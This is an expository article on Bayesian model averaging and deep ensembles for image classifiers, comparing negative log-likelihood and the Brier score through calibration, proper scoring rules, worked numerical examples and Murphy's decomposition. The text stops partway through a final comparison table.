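# Bayesian model averaging and the measurement of predictive uncertainty in deep image classifiers: negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

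## Predicted probabilities, trained weights and the Bayesian average

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as cat, dog and fox. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, whose output depends on a large number of adjustable values called weights. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, while Bayesian model averaging (BMA) uses many sets, each plausible given the training images, and averages the probabilities they produce. Researchers hope that these averaged probabilities are more trustworthy than those of any single network. They usually check this with two scores, the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, and the Brier score, which is a squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer.

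### From pixels to probabilities

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels enters the network as 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one number per class, positive or negative, and these numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

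$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. Together, the probabilities for one image form the predictive distribution, and the largest is the confidence.

Suppose the logits for cat, dog and fox are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Tripling the logits to 6, 3 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.95 for the cat, 0.05 for the dog and almost zero for the fox, but keeps the classes in the same order. A second network whose logits were always three times those of the first would therefore classify every image the same way and have the same accuracy, while its probabilities would look more certain.

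Accuracy alone can't settle which of the two to believe. We also have to compare confidence with how often the predictions are correct, and a classifier is calibrated when they match. For example, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. A stricter version applies the same test to every class, so that about 30% of all images given probability 0.3 for "fox" should be foxes. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) give the example of a clinic that sends images with low-confidence predictions to a physician and accepts the rest. An overconfident classifier would then let through mistakes that a calibrated one of equal accuracy would have sent for review.

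### How overconfidence became a research subject

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from a few public image collections:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, with 10,000 of them kept for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images in 100 classes, so each class has far fewer examples.
- ImageNet, in its 2012 version, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.
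- CIFAR-10-C consists of CIFAR-10 test images with artificial damage such as blur, at five levels of severity.

In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues repeated the check on the much deeper networks of the 2010s and got a different result. On CIFAR-100 they compared LeNet, an old 5-layer design, with a 110-layer ResNet. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. After predictions were sorted into confidence bins, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.53 percentage points for the ResNet and 4.85 for LeNet.

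Guo and colleagues' explanation starts from the training loss, which is the NLL on the training images. Once a large network classifies nearly all of those images correctly, the loss can still fall if the probabilities move closer to one, so training keeps pushing them up. In one run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the NLL on test images got worse. Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated in their experiments, as were networks trained with weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though they did not claim to have shown causes. They also found a repair that takes little computation, temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number. It cut the ResNet's calibration gap to 1.26 points and left its accuracy unchanged.

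The finding has not held for every later design. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 models from 16 families and found several, including the Vision Transformer, that were both accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer families, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. Their ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, with an average gap of 9.4 points between confidence and accuracy, while a Vision Transformer with 81.8% accuracy had a gap of 3.8. Overconfidence therefore seems to depend on the architecture and training recipe. This matters for Bayesian averaging because many of its best-known experiments on CIFAR use ResNets and similar convolutional networks, which are overconfident.

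### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Fix a set of weights $w$ and run the network over the training data $\mathcal{D}$, which consists of images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. The likelihood is the probability that the network gives to all the correct labels together:

$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)=\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$$

Weights that fit the labels well have a high likelihood. The prior $p(w)$ is a probability distribution over weights chosen before looking at the data, very often a normal distribution centred on zero with some standard deviation $\alpha$, which makes huge weights improbable. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data:

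$$p(w\mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides, with the normal prior filled in, gives

$$-\log p(w\mid\mathcal{D}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w) + \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\alpha^2} + \text{constant}$$

On the right-hand side, the sum is the usual training loss, and the squared length of the weight vector is the weight-decay penalty, which is stronger when the prior is narrower. Lowering their total raises the posterior density. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, does this in small steps, each computed on a small batch of images. It ends near one high point of the posterior and so gives a point estimate, a single set of weights.

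The match is not quite exact in practice. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) notes that weight decay equals this explicit penalty when SGD runs without momentum, a running average of past steps. Most people do use momentum, and the implied prior is then only roughly of this form. The posterior of a deep network also has many peaks, and the one SGD finds may not be the highest.

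Even the highest point of the posterior would be a poor summary of it. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, distinguish the height of the posterior from the probability it holds in a region. In a space with millions of dimensions, a narrow peak can be very tall and contain almost no probability, while a broad, slightly lower region holds nearly all of it. Averaging over the posterior gives weight to that broad region, while training to a point estimate favors height.

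### The average over weights

The Bayesian model average of the predictive distribution for a new image $x$ is

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw$$

In words: take every possible set of weights, compute its probabilities for the image, and weight them by the posterior. Given the model and the prior, this follows from the basic rules of probability and nobody disputes it. The trouble is that nobody can compute the integral for a deep network. In practice researchers draw $M$ weight samples $w_1,\dots,w_M$ from the posterior, or from something close to it, and take a plain mean:

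$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_m)$$

The estimate of the Bayesian average is the unweighted mean of the sampled networks' predicted probabilities, since a correct sampler already draws more networks from probable regions. Averaging the network weights would instead give a single new network. Ordinary training amounts to keeping only one term of the average, the prediction at the point estimate.

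An invented example with three weight samples shows what the average does. Each cell gives the probabilities for cat, dog and fox.

| | Clear photograph of a cat | Blurred photograph of a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 |
| Network B | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.15, 0.80, 0.05 |
| Network C | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 |
| Average | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 |

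On the clear photograph the networks agree and the average stays at 0.96. On the blurred one each network predicts a different class, with confidences of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and the average falls to 0.45. All three networks may fit the training images equally well, but those images don't determine how to classify the blurred photograph. Someone who had trained only network B would have seen a confident prediction of "dog" and no sign of the alternatives.

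Averaging therefore has little effect where the posterior is narrow or where different weights give the same predictions. Wilson and Izmailov argue that deep networks are usually far from that situation, because many different solutions fit the data. They also call reliance on a single solution the fundamental reason for miscalibration, which seems too strong. The confidence of an average can never exceed the mean confidence of its members (0.45 against 0.77 for the blurred cat). Averaging can correct overconfidence, but it would, if anything, make an underconfident network, such as the ConvNeXt that Hekler and colleagues tested, even less confident.

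An average of 0.45 for "cat" can also arise without any disagreement, if all three networks give the blurred photograph the same 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. The doubt is then about the label, because the picture itself leaves the class open. People may differ over such a picture too, and *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes a dataset, CIFAR-10S, that records graded labels from individual annotators for this reason. Researchers call doubt about the label aleatoric uncertainty and doubt about the weights epistemic uncertainty. The standard way to separate them uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The mean entropy of the separate predictions is taken as the label part, and the entropy of the average minus that mean is taken as the weight part. For the blurred cat in the table, the total is 1.06 (in natural-log units), of which 0.63 belongs to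 the label and 0.43 to the weights; for the clear cat, the weight part is below 0.01. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that these figures are only estimates of the uncertainty that more data would leave or remove, and that they can be badly wrong. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which all training data come from one region and the question concerns another, so collecting more of the same data never shrinks the epistemic part. NLL and the Brier score, computed on the average, give two averages with the same probabilities the same score, whether the doubt is about the label or the weights.

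### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble computes nearly the same sum by a much simpler method. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) built one by training several copies of the same network, five by default, and averaging their probabilities. Each copy started from different random weights and saw the training images in a different random order. They trained every copy on the full dataset because giving each one its own random resample made results worse.

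Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks and argued that ensembles differ in principle from Bayesian model averaging (BMA). BMA assumes that one set of weights is right and averages over many only because the data haven't yet identified it. An ensemble combines models, and the combination may be better than anything a single member could express. Wilson and Izmailov reply that this describes some ensembles but not deep ones. The members of a deep ensemble share one architecture and one training objective, so as data accumulate and the posterior concentrates on one solution, the members should converge on it too.

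Their argument for treating a deep ensemble as a rough BMA is based on approximating the integral. Two weight samples that produce the same predictions add almost nothing to the average, so a few networks from separate high-density regions of the posterior can approximate it better than many samples from one region. On a toy regression problem, an ensemble of 50 networks came closer to a near-exact answer from long sampling runs than a common approximation confined to one region did. The CIFAR-10 results in *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging* (Holodnak and Wollaber, 2021) fit this argument. Adding separately trained networks kept improving the Brier score up to sixteen networks, the most tested, while extra samples from around each network improved it little or not at all. Holodnak and Wollaber attributed the second result to their simple sampling methods,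 so it doesn't rule out a benefit from sampling around each network.

Unlike a sampler that works correctly, a deep ensemble does not approach the true posterior as its number of samples grows. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasting, explains that training always ends near a high point of the posterior and never supplies the weights in between. The number of members that land in each region also depends on the optimiser and need not match the region's share of the posterior.

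Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) argue in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* that a deep ensemble performs an exact Bayesian average if the prior is learned from the training data. If the prior can take any shape, the best-fitting one puts all its probability on weights that maximise the likelihood. These weights all fit the data equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged and the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble whose members all reach that maximum is one such distribution. The proof is sound, but all the learning takes place in the choice of prior. It gives no reason to expect five trained networks to reproduce the average under a prior fixed in advance, such as the normal prior above.

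## Scoring predictions with negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

Researchers score predicted probabilities in the same way whether the probabilities come from one trained network, a deep ensemble or samples from a posterior. They compare the predictive distribution for each test image, which was not used in training, with the image's correct label. For a Bayesian average, they normally average the probabilities first and score the result. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score each reduce this comparison to one number, where lower is better, but the two scores can rank a pair of classifiers differently.

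### The two formulas

Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that a classifier gives to class $k$ on test image $i$, and let $y_i$ be the correct class. For $N$ test images,

$$\text{NLL}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{i,y_i}$$

With natural logarithms, the negative log-likelihood is 0 when the correct class has probability 1, 0.69 when it has probability 0.5, and 2.30 when it has probability 0.1. Each further tenfold drop in probability adds 2.30. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and report the score in bits. Multiplying by 0.693 converts bits to natural units. Negative log-likelihood is the training loss computed on test images, and machine-learning papers often call it log loss or cross-entropy.

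The other score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way to grade forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to "hedge", that is, to announce whatever earned the best grade instead of what they believed. Let $o_{ik}$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Then

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik}-o_{ik})^2$$

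For one image with correct class $y$, multiplying out the squares gives $1-2p_y+\sum_k p_k^2$, a form that makes the proofs below short.

In Brier's own example, ten forecasts of rain or no rain score 0.19, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who knew only that frequency would have given rain a probability of 0.3 every time and scored 0.42. Giving 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. Knowing how common rain is therefore improves the score a little, and being able to tell wet days from dry ones improves it much more.

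### Converting between versions of the Brier score

Brier summed the squared differences over all classes, so the score ranges from 0 to 2. Many papers use a different version under the same name, but the Brier scores below use Brier's sum unless the text says otherwise.

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, divides the Brier score by the number of classes, $K$, and describes this as modern usage. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tests language models as forecasters, does the same. The worst possible value of this version is $2/K$, or 0.002 on ImageNet, rather than the 1 that Lane gives. Lane also divides the multiclass NLL by $K$, so those figures need multiplying by $K$ for comparison with the formula above.

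For two classes, most statisticians use only the squared error in the probability of "yes". The squared error for "no" is the same, so this version is half of Brier's. The two versions are easy to confuse. By default, *brier_score_loss* in the Python library scikit-learn halves the score for two classes but not for three or more. Four example predictions in its documentation score 0.0375 with the halving and 0.075 without it. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from decision trees, uses the full sum even for two classes.

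Two other variants change the zero point or the sign. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) drops the constant 1 from the expanded formula. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the standard reference on the theory, treats scores as rewards, so higher is better. The table shows how to convert each version to the sum over classes. Its last column gives each version's score for the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) when the first class is correct.

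| Version | Range | To get the sum over classes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over classes | 0 to 2 | leave unchanged | 0.14 |
| Divided by number of classes $K$ | 0 to $2/K$ | multiply by $K$ | 0.047 |
| One component (two classes only) | 0 to 1 | multiply by 2 | – |
| Constant left out | −1 to 1 | add 1 | −0.86 |
| Sign reversed | −2 to 0 | multiply by −1 | −0.14 |

Dividing the Brier score by the number of classes also distorts comparisons between datasets. A classifier that gives every class the same probability has a summed score of 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on CIFAR-100. After division the scores are 0.09 and 0.0099, so guessing appears about nine times better on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset.

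### Why the true probabilities score best

Suppose the label of an image is drawn from class probabilities $q = (q_1,\dots,q_K)$, which are unknown for a real photograph. Gneiting and Raftery call a score proper if no prediction $p$ has a better average score than $q$, and strictly proper if every prediction other than $q$ has a worse one. NLL and the Brier score are both strictly proper.

For NLL, the expected score of $p$ is $-\sum_k q_k\log p_k$, and that of the truth is $-\sum_k q_k\log q_k$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the excess cost of reporting $p$:

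$$\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To show that it is never negative, use the fact that $\log t\le t-1$ for every positive $t$, with equality only at $t=1$. Put $t=p_k/q_k$ and sum over the classes with $q_k>0$:

$$\sum_k q_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}\;\le\;\sum_k q_k\left(\frac{p_k}{q_k}-1\right)=\sum_k p_k-1\;\le\;0$$

The left-hand side is minus the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero. It equals zero only if $p_k=q_k$ for every class. (If some $p_k$ is zero where $q_k$ is not, the divergence is infinite and the claim holds anyway.)

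For the Brier score, averaging $1-2p_y+\sum_k p_k^2$ over the possible labels gives $1-2\sum_k q_kp_k+\sum_k p_k^2$. The truth scores $1-\sum_k q_k^2$. The difference is

$$\sum_k p_k^2-2\sum_k q_kp_k+\sum_k q_k^2=\sum_k(p_k-q_k)^2$$

This is the squared distance between prediction and truth, and it is zero only when they coincide.

NLL and the Brier score penalize errors in predicted probabilities differently. If a photograph shows a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog otherwise, predicting either 0.9 or 0.5 for "cat" is off by 0.2 and raises the expected Brier score from 0.42 to 0.50. The expected NLL rises from 0.611 to 0.765 for the overconfident prediction, but only to 0.693 for the underconfident one. A method that makes probabilities less extreme can therefore improve NLL more than the Brier score for the ResNets that Guo and colleagues found to be overconfident.

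Some natural alternatives are not strictly proper. One is the average probability given to the correct class, which Gneiting and Raftery call the linear score. In the cat example, an honest report of 0.7 scores $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$ on average, while a false claim of certainty scores 0.70. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 0.51 and 0.99 for "cat" both lead to the right class 70% of the time.

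Softmax never produces an exact zero in theory, but computer rounding can, and the log score is infinite if an event given zero probability happens. Programs therefore often replace very small probabilities with a fixed minimum before taking the logarithm. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, points out that the log score with a floor of 0.001 is no longer proper. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.0005. A forecaster who says 0 gets the same penalty as an honest one if the event happens, because the floor applies to both, and a slightly smaller penalty if it doesn't. The effect on expected scores is tiny, but the floor also caps the penalty for a gross error, at 6.9 for a floor of 0.001 and at 34.5 for a floor of $10^{-15}$. Two papers with different floors can therefore report different NLLs for the same predictions.

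Even the true probabilities $q$ have an expected score above zero unless they are all 0 or 1. *Random Forest Calibration* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2025) splits the expected score into the excess from predicting probabilities other than $q$ and a remainder that depends only on $q$, so averaging over weights cannot lower the remainder. For NLL the remainder is the entropy of $q$, and for the Brier score it is $1-\sum_k q_k^2$, the Gini index. If 60% of careful observers would label a photograph "cat" and 40% "dog", and those shares are the true probabilities, the remainder is 0.67 for NLL and 0.48 for the Brier score.

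This remainder can be larger than the differences between good and bad predictions. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated outcomes from two medical models, so the true probabilities were known. Perfect predictions of who smokes had a median one-component Brier score of 0.168. Predictions of osteoporosis that were 0.1 too high scored better, at 0.064, because osteoporosis was rarer and easier to rule out. So a lower score on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100 isn't evidence that the first classifier's probabilities are closer to the truth. A low score also doesn't guarantee calibration, because negative log-likelihood and the Brier score both improve when predictions separate the classes better.

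### Confident errors and the remaining classes

Compare a mild correct prediction with a confident wrong one, where the first class is correct each time:

| Predicted probabilities | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.005, 0.99, 0.005 | 5.30 | 1.97 |
| 0.000001, 0.99, 0.009999 | 13.82 | 1.98 |

From the first row to the second, NLL grows by a factor of about 15 and the Brier score by about 14. In the last row, the probability of the correct class falls from one in 200 to one in a million. NLL, which has no maximum, rises by 8.5, while the Brier score barely changes because it is already close to its maximum of 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, makes a similar comparison for two classes, where a wrong prediction made with probability 0.99 has a log loss of 4.6 and a one-component Brier score of 0.98.

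The Brier score uses the whole predicted distribution, whereas NLL depends only on the probability of the correct class, a property that statisticians call locality, as *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) notes. Suppose a CIFAR-100 classifier assigns probability 0.5 to the correct class. Its NLL for that image is 0.69 however the other 0.5 is distributed. Its Brier score is 0.50 if the rest is all on one wrong class, and 0.25 if it is spread evenly over all 99 wrong classes. With $K$ classes and a fixed probability $p_y$ on the correct class, the Brier score lies between $\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2$ and $2(1-p_y)^2$. These limits are equal when there are two classes, because one probability determines the other.

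Statisticians disagree about whether a score should depend on the probabilities given to the wrong classes. Gneiting and Raftery quote José Bernardo, who argued in 1979 that only the probability attached to the true value should matter when judging a scientist's final conclusions. They consider this debatable and mention meteorologists who want to give credit for near misses. The Brier score gives no credit for near misses between classes. A classifier that puts 0.3 on "dog" for a picture of a cat gets the same score as one that puts 0.3 on "truck", if their other probabilities match. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* constructs scores that take relationships between classes into account.

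Neither score can replace accuracy, because both can rate a wrong prediction better than a correct one. Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, discusses a prediction of 0.51, 0.49 and 0 where the second class is correct. Its Brier score is 0.520, which is better than the 0.653 for a correct prediction of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 where the first class is correct. NLL ranks them the same way, at 0.71 and 1.08. Ahmadian sees this as a problem when the score decides which version of a network to keep, and shows that with three classes, adding any penalty above 1/6 to wrong predictions would give every correct prediction a better Brier score than every wrong one. The original ranking is still reasonable as a judgement of the probabilities, since the wrong prediction gave the true class 0.49 and the correct one gave it only 0.34.

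### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Unbounded penalties can reverse a ranking. Suppose two invented classifiers for a two-class problem are tested on the same 100 images, and each gets 99 right and one wrong. Classifier A gives the true class a probability of 0.95 on the 99 images and 0.000001 on the one it misses. Classifier B is less confident, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the true class. The table adds up the penalties before dividing by 100.

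| | A, NLL | B, NLL | A, Brier | B, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 correct images | 5.08 | 10.43 | 0.495 | 1.98 |
| 1 missed image | 13.82 | 2.30 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| Average over 100 | 0.189 | 0.127 | 0.025 | 0.036 |

B has the better NLL and A has the better Brier score. A scores better on both measures for the 99 correctly classified images. On the missed image, A's NLL penalty exceeds B's by 11.5, which is enough to outweigh A's lead on the other 99. Its Brier penalty exceeds B's by only 0.38, which is too little to outweigh that lead. A would have had the better NLL too if it had assigned the missed image's true class a probability above about 0.0005, so the NLL ranking here depends on how small that one probability is.

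A result by the statistician Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, helps to explain the disagreement. Imagine an inspector who stops a machine whenever the predicted probability of a fault is above some threshold $c$. A missed fault costs $1-c$ and a needless stop costs $c$. (With these costs, $c$ is the sensible threshold.) Under mild conditions, every proper score for two classes is a sum of such costs over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with some weight $w(c)$ on each. Suppose the prediction was $p$ and the fault occurs. Inspectors with thresholds above $p$ did not stop the machine, and their total cost is

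$$\int_p^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc$$

This integral equals $(1-p)^2$, the one-component Brier score, when the weight is a constant 2, and $-\log p$ when $w(c)=\frac{1}{c(1-c)}$. The Brier score gives all thresholds the same weight, while NLL gives most weight to those near 0 and 1. The NLL weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 100 at 0.01 and about 1,000 at 0.001. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a study of rules for combining probabilities, gives these same weights for the two scores and concludes that the scores can rank such rules differently.

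On the missed image, A leads to worse decisions than B only at thresholds between 0.000001 and 0.1. That is about a tenth of the range from 0 to 1, but it includes some of the thresholds with the greatest weight in NLL. A is therefore a poor choice for someone who acts on a "fox" probability of one in a thousand, but the difference between A and B doesn't affect someone who acts only at thresholds near 0.5.

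### Jewson's objection

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. He considers an event with probability 0.1 and two constant forecasts, 0 and 0.25. The expected one-component Brier score is 0.1 for the forecast of 0 and 0.1125 for the forecast of 0.25, so the forecast of 0 scores better. Jewson calls that forecast "a disaster" because it rules out something that happens one time in ten, whereas 0.25 is merely too high. He finds the same ranking for an event with probability 1/1000 and forecasts of 0 and 1/400. He suggests that people intuitively compare probabilities by their ratio, while the Brier score depends on their difference. He recommends the likelihood instead, which gives the forecast of 0 the worst possible score once the event occurs.

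Hoessly reworks the example and gets the same numbers, but does not count them against the Brier score. Compared with forecasting the true probability of 0.1, each forecast raises the expected score by its squared error, which is $0.1^2=0.01$ for the forecast of 0 and $0.15^2=0.0225$ for the forecast of 0.25. With two classes, the forecast nearer the true probability always has the better expected Brier score, which Hoessly lists among the score's attractions. The example is also consistent with propriety, which guarantees that the true probability has a better expected score than either forecast but does not determine how two wrong forecasts should rank.

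The dispute is about which decisions matter. Acting on the forecast of 0 gives worse results at thresholds below 0.1, where the inspector should stop the machine but doesn't. Acting on 0.25 gives worse results at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.25, where the inspector stops it needlessly. The second range is wider, so the forecast of 0 scores better when all thresholds have equal weight. With the weights of NLL, thresholds close to zero outweigh all the others. Jewson is right for anyone who must guard against unlikely events, but the example doesn't show that the Brier score is wrong in general.

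His argument for the likelihood also has a gap. He writes that the forecast of 0.25 has a higher likelihood than the forecast of 0 in every sample, but this is true only if the event occurs at least once. There is a 35% chance that it never occurs in ten trials, and the forecast of 0 then has a likelihood of 1. Similarly, NLL penalises an overconfident probability severely only if the test set includes an image for which the prediction is wrong.

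### Which uses favour which score

NLL is suitable when a confident error would have very serious consequences, or when small probabilities must be accurate in relative terms. A screening program that acts on a one-in-a-thousand chance of disease needs to distinguish 0.001 from 0.00001, and the Brier score is almost the same for both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends NLL for avoiding catastrophic false confidence. NLL is also the natural measure of how much probability a model assigned to a whole set of test labels, since it uses the same likelihood as the posterior.

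The Brier score is safer when some of the labels are wrong. Lane warns that a single image can dominate NLL, which could cause major problems in datasets with mislabelled examples. If a classifier gives 0.999999 to "cat" for a picture of a cat that an annotator has labelled "dog", the image's NLL is at least 13.8, while its Brier score is at most 2, so NLL severely penalizes the better classifier. *RCProb* reports the Brier score alongside log loss because the Brier score does not depend on where a program sets the floor for small probabilities.

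A bounded score is also easier to combine with other goals. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains language models to state their confidence, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus a Brier penalty on the stated confidence. If an answer is correct with probability $p$ and the stated confidence is also $p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, which always increases with $p$. Replacing the Brier penalty with the log score changes the expected reward to $p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$, which falls as $p$ rises from 0 to about 0.27. A model could then get a higher expected reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, than by giving one with a 27% chance of being right.

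Neither argument is decisive for comparing a Bayesian average with a single network on clean labels, so it makes sense to report both scores. If the scores rank the two classifiers differently, the first images to inspect are those where either classifier gave the true class a probability close to zero.

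## Separating calibration from accuracy within a score

A classifier can improve its negative log-likelihood (NLL) or Brier score through better calibration, meaning its probabilities move closer to the observed frequencies, or through better refinement, meaning its predictions separate the classes better. A Bayesian average might do either, and the total score doesn't show which. Both scores split exactly into a calibration part and a refinement part, so a classifier with worse calibration can still have the better score if its advantage in refinement is larger.

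### Murphy's split of the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the best-known version of the split in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). For a two-class question, such as whether a photograph shows a fox, the one-component Brier score is the squared error in the probability of "fox". Suppose a classifier uses only $J$ different probabilities. It gives probability $P_j$ to $n_j$ of the $N$ test images, and a fraction $f_j$ of those show foxes. The fraction over all $N$ images is $\bar f$. The label $y_i$ is 1 if image $i$ shows a fox and 0 otherwise.

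For an image in group $j$, write the error as $y_i-P_j=(y_i-f_j)+(f_j-P_j)$. Squaring gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term disappears when we add up the group, because the differences $y_i-f_j$ sum to zero. The average of $(y_i-f_j)^2$ is $f_j(1-f_j)$, the variance of the labels in the group. The average score within the group is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i\in j}(y_i-P_j)^2=(f_j-P_j)^2+f_j(1-f_j)$$

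The variance of all the labels, $\bar f(1-\bar f)$, equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the group fractions around $\bar f$. Averaging the scores over groups and using this rule for the last term gives Murphy's result:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_j\frac{n_j}{N}(f_j-P_j)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_j\frac{n_j}{N}(f_j-\bar f)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar f(1-\bar f)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

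Reliability is the calibration error. Despite its name, a high value is bad, and a calibrated classifier has a reliability of zero. Resolution is large when some groups contain many more foxes than average and others many fewer, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the test images, so it is the same for every classifier. Refinement is uncertainty minus resolution, which equals the average of $f_j(1-f_j)$. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) calls reliability "miscalibration" and resolution "discrimination".

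Murphy's derivation was long and partly geometrical. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, shows that every term is a Brier score or a difference between two Brier scores. The reliability is the drop in the score from replacing each prediction $P_j$ with the observed fraction $f_j$. The uncertainty is the score from predicting $\bar f$ for every image, and the resolution is the uncertainty minus the score obtained with $f_j$.

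### The same split for NLL

This subtraction doesn't depend on squares, so it also works for NLL. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) proved that, for any finite number of classes, every strictly proper score has such a split, with nonnegative reliability and resolution terms. DeGroot and Fienberg (1982) had found a similar result for two classes.

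Let $p$ be the predictive distribution for an image, and let $c$ be the class frequencies among all images with exactly that prediction. If labels follow $c$, the expected score of $p$ is the entropy $e(c)$, which is the score that $c$ itself would get, plus the divergence $d(p,c)$, which is the excess from predicting $p$ instead. Averaging over all images gives

$$\text{expected score}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(p,c)]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e(c)]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

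Murphy's other two terms follow from the score of a classifier that gives every image the overall class frequencies $\bar c$. That classifier's expected score within a group is $e(c)+d(\bar c,c)$. This is linear in $c$, so its average over all groups is $e(\bar c)$. Refinement therefore equals the uncertainty, $e(\bar c)$, minus the resolution, $\mathbb{E}[d(\bar c,c)]$.

For NLL, with $k$ running over the classes, the two parts are

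$$\text{NLL}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k c_k\log\frac{c_k}{p_k}\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_k c_k\log c_k\right]$$

The calibration error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predictions from the observed frequencies. Refinement is the average entropy of the label among images with the same prediction. It is zero if the prediction always determines the label and equals the entropy of the overall class frequencies if the prediction carries no information about the label.

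### Better scores with worse calibration

Suppose 500 of 1,000 test images show foxes. Classifier A gives "fox" a probability of 0.9 on 500 images, 400 of which show foxes, and 0.2 on the other 500, 100 of which show foxes. Classifier B gives 0.99 on 500 images, 450 of which show foxes, and 0.01 on the other 500, 50 of which show foxes. A third classifier always gives 0.5. The table uses the one-component Brier score. Some NLL rows differ from their totals by 0.001 because of rounding.

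| | A | B | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| Brier, calibration error | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Brier, refinement | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| **Brier, total** | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.250 |
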